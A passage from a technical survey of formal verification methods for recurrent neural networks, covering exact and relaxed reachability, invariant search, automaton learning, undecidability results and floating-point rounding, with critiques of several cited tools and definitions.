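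If a unit's value can be positive or negative, ReLU splits the star into one where the value stays the same and one where it becomes zero. With n hidden units and p outputs, there may be 2^(Tn+p) stars after T steps. The exact method follows all of them and can also trace a bad output back to the full set of inputs that cause it.

The relaxed method avoids splitting by enclosing both pieces of the ReLU curve in a triangle. This requires the range of each unit, and a setting determines how many ranges the method calculates precisely and how many it estimates quickly.

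#### Results and a disagreement

Tran and colleagues tested networks that recognise speakers, using 25 input sequences and ε = 0.01. Each sequence repeats the same 40 numbers at every step. On a small network with one recurrent layer, the exact method was about ten times as fast as unrolling at 20 steps. The difficulty depended heavily on the input. Some inputs produced a single star and took 0.01 seconds, while the hardest grew quickly:

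| Steps | Stars | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.05 s |
| 10 | 34 | 1.2 s |
| 15 | 377 | 19 s |
| 20 | 4,181 | 378 s |

At 20 steps, the network was not robust for 12 of the 25 inputs. This contradicts published results from RnnVerify, an earlier tool based on invariants, which had certified the same network as robust for all 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20. Tran and colleagues also ran RnnVerify with ε = 1, a hundred times the original limit, and it still certified every input. A sound verifier cannot certify a network that has a counterexample, so either the tool has an error or it was used incorrectly.

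Each of these checks concerns only the final answer. One input was robust at 5 steps, not robust at 10, and robust again at 15 and 20. A robustness formula with G requires a check at every step up to the chosen length.

Larger networks needed the relaxed method. The next table gives the number of inputs certified at 20 steps, with the time in brackets. The units are in two recurrent layers, followed by five feedforward layers.

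| Recurrent units | All ranges precise | All ranges estimated | RnnVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 9 (92 s) | 6 (0.3 s) | 25 (8 s) |
| 4 + 0 | 25 (0.1 s) | 24 (0.05 s) | 12 (151 s) |
| 4 + 4 | 21 (509 s) | 12 (0.4 s) | 8 (3 s) |
| 8 + 0 | 17 (11 s) | 9 (0.07 s) | 2 (14 s) |

The disagreement makes RnnVerify's certificates hard to interpret, so the columns for the relaxed method are more useful for comparison. Using precise ranges certified up to nine more inputs than the relaxed method, but took over a thousand times as long on the network with 4 + 4 units.

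### Searching for invariants

None of the fixed-length methods can prove an "always" formula for runs of unlimited length. Hosseini and Lomuscio present what they describe as the first sound algorithm for doing so when a recurrent network controls a system in an uncertain environment. The algorithm computes every action the network could take while the system is in a safe state, then checks whether all the resulting next states are safe. This tests whether the property is itself inductive. As in the two-unit example, a true property can fail this test.

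Hosseini and colleagues search more widely, from two directions. The forward search starts with the initial states and adds the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If a step adds nothing new, the collected states form an invariant. The other search starts with all conceivable states and applies the update repeatedly until every remaining state is safe.

On the paired running example, the forward search never finishes, because the largest gap keeps growing and every step adds new states. The search from above starts with a gap of 4, which shrinks to 2.1, 1.15, 0.675 and so on, approaching 0.2 without reaching it. For δ = 0.25, it succeeds after seven steps, when the gap is 0.23. For δ = 0.2, neither search ends, although the invariant |gap| ≤ 0.2 takes one line to check. Loosening δ slightly can therefore make an automatic proof succeed.

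Hosseini and colleagues tested the searches on networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. The property required the cart always to stay within one unit of the centre and the pole's angle never to exceed a given limit. As printed, the formula restricts the angle in only one direction.

| Network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| one recurrent layer of 16 units | violated for all four limits | 2–3 s |
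| two recurrent layers of 16 units | proved for all four limits | 5–12 s |
| one recurrent layer of 32 units | proved for the strictest limit, π/40 | 41 s |
| one recurrent layer of 32 units | no answer for π/30 or π/10 | over 10,000 s |

The last two rows show how erratic such searches can be. A proof for π/40 is also a proof for any larger angle, but the tool treated each limit as a new problem and ran out of time on two easier ones. The proofs use piecewise-linear approximations of the trigonometric functions in the cart's physics, so they apply to the real equations only if the approximation error is accounted for.

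The method for refuting "eventually" properties looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached its goal, since such a run can loop forever. The printed algorithm only tests whether the sets of states possible at two different steps overlap, which doesn't show that any single run repeats a state. Suppose a counter starts at 0 or 1 and goes up by one at each step. The value 1 is possible both at the start and after one step, but no run repeats a value. The algorithm would report that the counter may never reach 10, although it always does. Robustness is an "always" property, so this problem does not affect it.

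Zhang and colleagues make invariants easier to find by exploiting the structure of the task. The task imitates an experiment in which people watch moving dots and then report their direction. Each run has 110 steps divided into three phases, and the kind of input stays the same throughout a phase. They compute the exact set of states for some steps, then switch to an approximation and look for a set that the update maps into itself. If they find one, it covers the rest of the phase. If the approximation is too coarse to prove the property, they use the apparent counterexample to choose where to refine it.

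### Learning an automaton from the network

The methods above all use the network's weights, but *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, presents one that needs only the network's outputs. It applies to networks that read a sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, called a word, and accept or reject it. The method builds a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that also accepts or rejects words.

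1. A learning algorithm called L* runs the network on chosen words and proposes an automaton that gives the same answers.
2. A model checker searches the automaton for a word that it accepts but the specification forbids.
3. If there is such a word, the network reads it too. If the network also accepts it, the word is a genuine counterexample. If not, the automaton was wrong and L* corrects it.
4. If there is no such word, the program compares the network with the automaton on random words. Any word that only the network accepts goes back to L*. If the program finds none, it reports that the property holds.

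Any counterexample the procedure reports is real, but a verdict that the property holds is only statistical. In the main experiment, this verdict meant that, with a probability of at least 99.95%, fewer than 0.05% of random words violate the specification. The procedure may also run forever, because a recurrent network can recognise patterns that no finite automaton can.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones on 138 randomly generated problems.

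| Method | Problems with a violation found | Average time | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Learn a full automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Learn and check together | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

Random testing found the most violations, but shorter words make it easier to see what went wrong. The automaton can also reveal a whole family of errors. For the counterexample "abcee", the automaton contained a loop that reads "abce", and the network made the same mistake when that loop was repeated any number of times from 1 to 100. The researchers found a loop of this kind for 81 of the 109 violations.

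For robustness, the specification describes all words that differ from a given word in at most r places, and the network should accept all of them. On such tasks, the combined method averaged 15.7 seconds for two simple languages, compared with 24.0 seconds for random testing.

However, the formal definition of robustness in this work is too weak for a single word. It limits the probability that a random word is both close to the given word and misclassified. For a word of 100 letters from a two-letter alphabet, about 79 million words differ in at most five places. The probability that a random word is one of them is below 10^−22, so the definition holds even if the network misclassifies them all. In their tests of the simpler sampling methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues drew altered words directly from this neighbourhood, which avoids the problem. But a small share of misclassified neighbours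 could still be enough for an attacker.

### What theory rules out

Given enough time, a program can always decide whether a ReLU network is robust over a fixed number of steps. Unrolling a recurrent network turns the question into one about a feedforward network, and deciding whether some input to such a network leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

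Formulas that quantify over branching futures can be harder to check. Bounded CTL allows such formulas but limits every temporal operator to a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and Lomuscio, summarising earlier results, report that checking a bounded CTL formula is PSpace-hard and in coNExpTime. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, and if the formula is false, exponential time is enough to check a suitable certificate. These results assume a feedforward ReLU network and a piecewise linear environment with finitely many possible next states. With three next states at each step, ten steps give 59,049 paths.

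Robustness allows infinitely many inputs at each step, so it does not fit this model directly. For sequences of a fixed length, we can make it fit by storing both complete input sequences in the initial state and feeding them to the two copies one step at a time.

#### Why unlimited time is different

Without a limit on the number of steps, no program can decide every case. The proof encodes a Turing machine in a piecewise-linear system. The machine's tape uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2. The system stores the part of the tape to the left of the reading head as the digits of one number and the part to the right as the digits of another.

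Suppose the left part of the machine's tape is stored as 0.12, with the nearest symbol first. To add a 2 at the front, the system computes (2 + 0.12)/10 = 0.212. To remove it, the system computes 10·0.212 − 2 = 0.12. ReLU units can carry out these operations and read off the first digit. Deciding whether the system ever reaches a certain state is then equivalent to deciding whether the machine ever halts, and Turing proved that no program can do that for all machines.

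Robustness for all time has the same difficulty. A recurrent network can simulate such a machine, output 0 until the machine halts, and from then on output 100 times the current input. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this network is robust exactly if the machine never halts.

This is why a search for an invariant can fail even when the network is robust. If a network is not robust, an exact solver will eventually find a violation by checking one step, then two, and so on. If every robust network had an invariant made of finitely many linear conditions, another program could find one by testing every candidate of that form in turn. Running both programs side by side would then settle every case, which is impossible, so some robust networks have no invariant of this form.

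#### Every property of the function

Dantsin and Wolpert prove a much broader result about extensional properties, which depend only on the function that a network computes. Robustness is one such property, but running time is not. They show that no program can decide any extensional property that some networks have and others lack. This is a version of Rice's theorem, which is the same result for ordinary programs.

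The "RNN machine" relies on strong assumptions. Besides adding vectors, multiplying them by matrices and applying ReLU, it can jump between instructions and use unlimited storage. It calculates with exact fractions and may never stop. Rice's theorem applies to it because it can compute everything a Turing machine can. An ordinary recurrent layer has a fixed number of hidden units and produces an output after every step, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

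Dantsin and Wolpert point out that their result does not rule out algorithms for restricted classes of networks. Contractions with a known factor are one such class, since a single division gives the bound on the gap. Fixed-precision networks are another in principle, because they have finitely many states. But 16 hidden units with 32 bits each allow about 10^154 states, and the paired system has the square of that number.

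### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results.

Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits, and the running example receives the inputs 0, 0, 0.88 in one run and 0.1, 0.1, 0.98 in the other. The first run ends at 0.88. In the second, the state is 0.1, then 0.15, and then 0.075 + 0.98 = 1.055, which the computer rounds to 1.1. The computed gap is therefore 0.22, although the exact gap is 0.175 and the invariant proves that the exact gap never exceeds 0.2. The proof is correct for the function in exact arithmetic, but the computer runs a different function because it rounds.

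A proof can account for rounding by treating it as a further disturbance. In double precision, with inputs between −1 and 1, each addition in the running example is off by at most about 1.1·10^−16. Over any number of steps, these errors can add at most about 4.4·10^−16 to the gap between the two runs. The guarantee for the real code is therefore 0.2 plus this amount, so a δ of 0.2001 is safe. The total stays bounded because contraction dampens old rounding errors just as it dampens old input changes.

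The verifier also rounds, but it can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that its ranges still contain the exact values. The proof is then sound for the theoretical network, but not necessarily for the deployed one. For example, (1 + 10^16) − 10^16 equals 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in double precision, because 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16. A machine that performs the subtraction first gets 1. Someone could hide such a calculation in a network and use it as a switch that changes the output only on certain machines.

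To rule this out, the proof must cover the precision and order of operations that the deployed software uses, or every order it might use. This makes verification harder, because rounding turns each addition into a function with very many small jumps. A counterexample is simpler to check, by running both input sequences on the deployed software and measuring the gap between the outputs.
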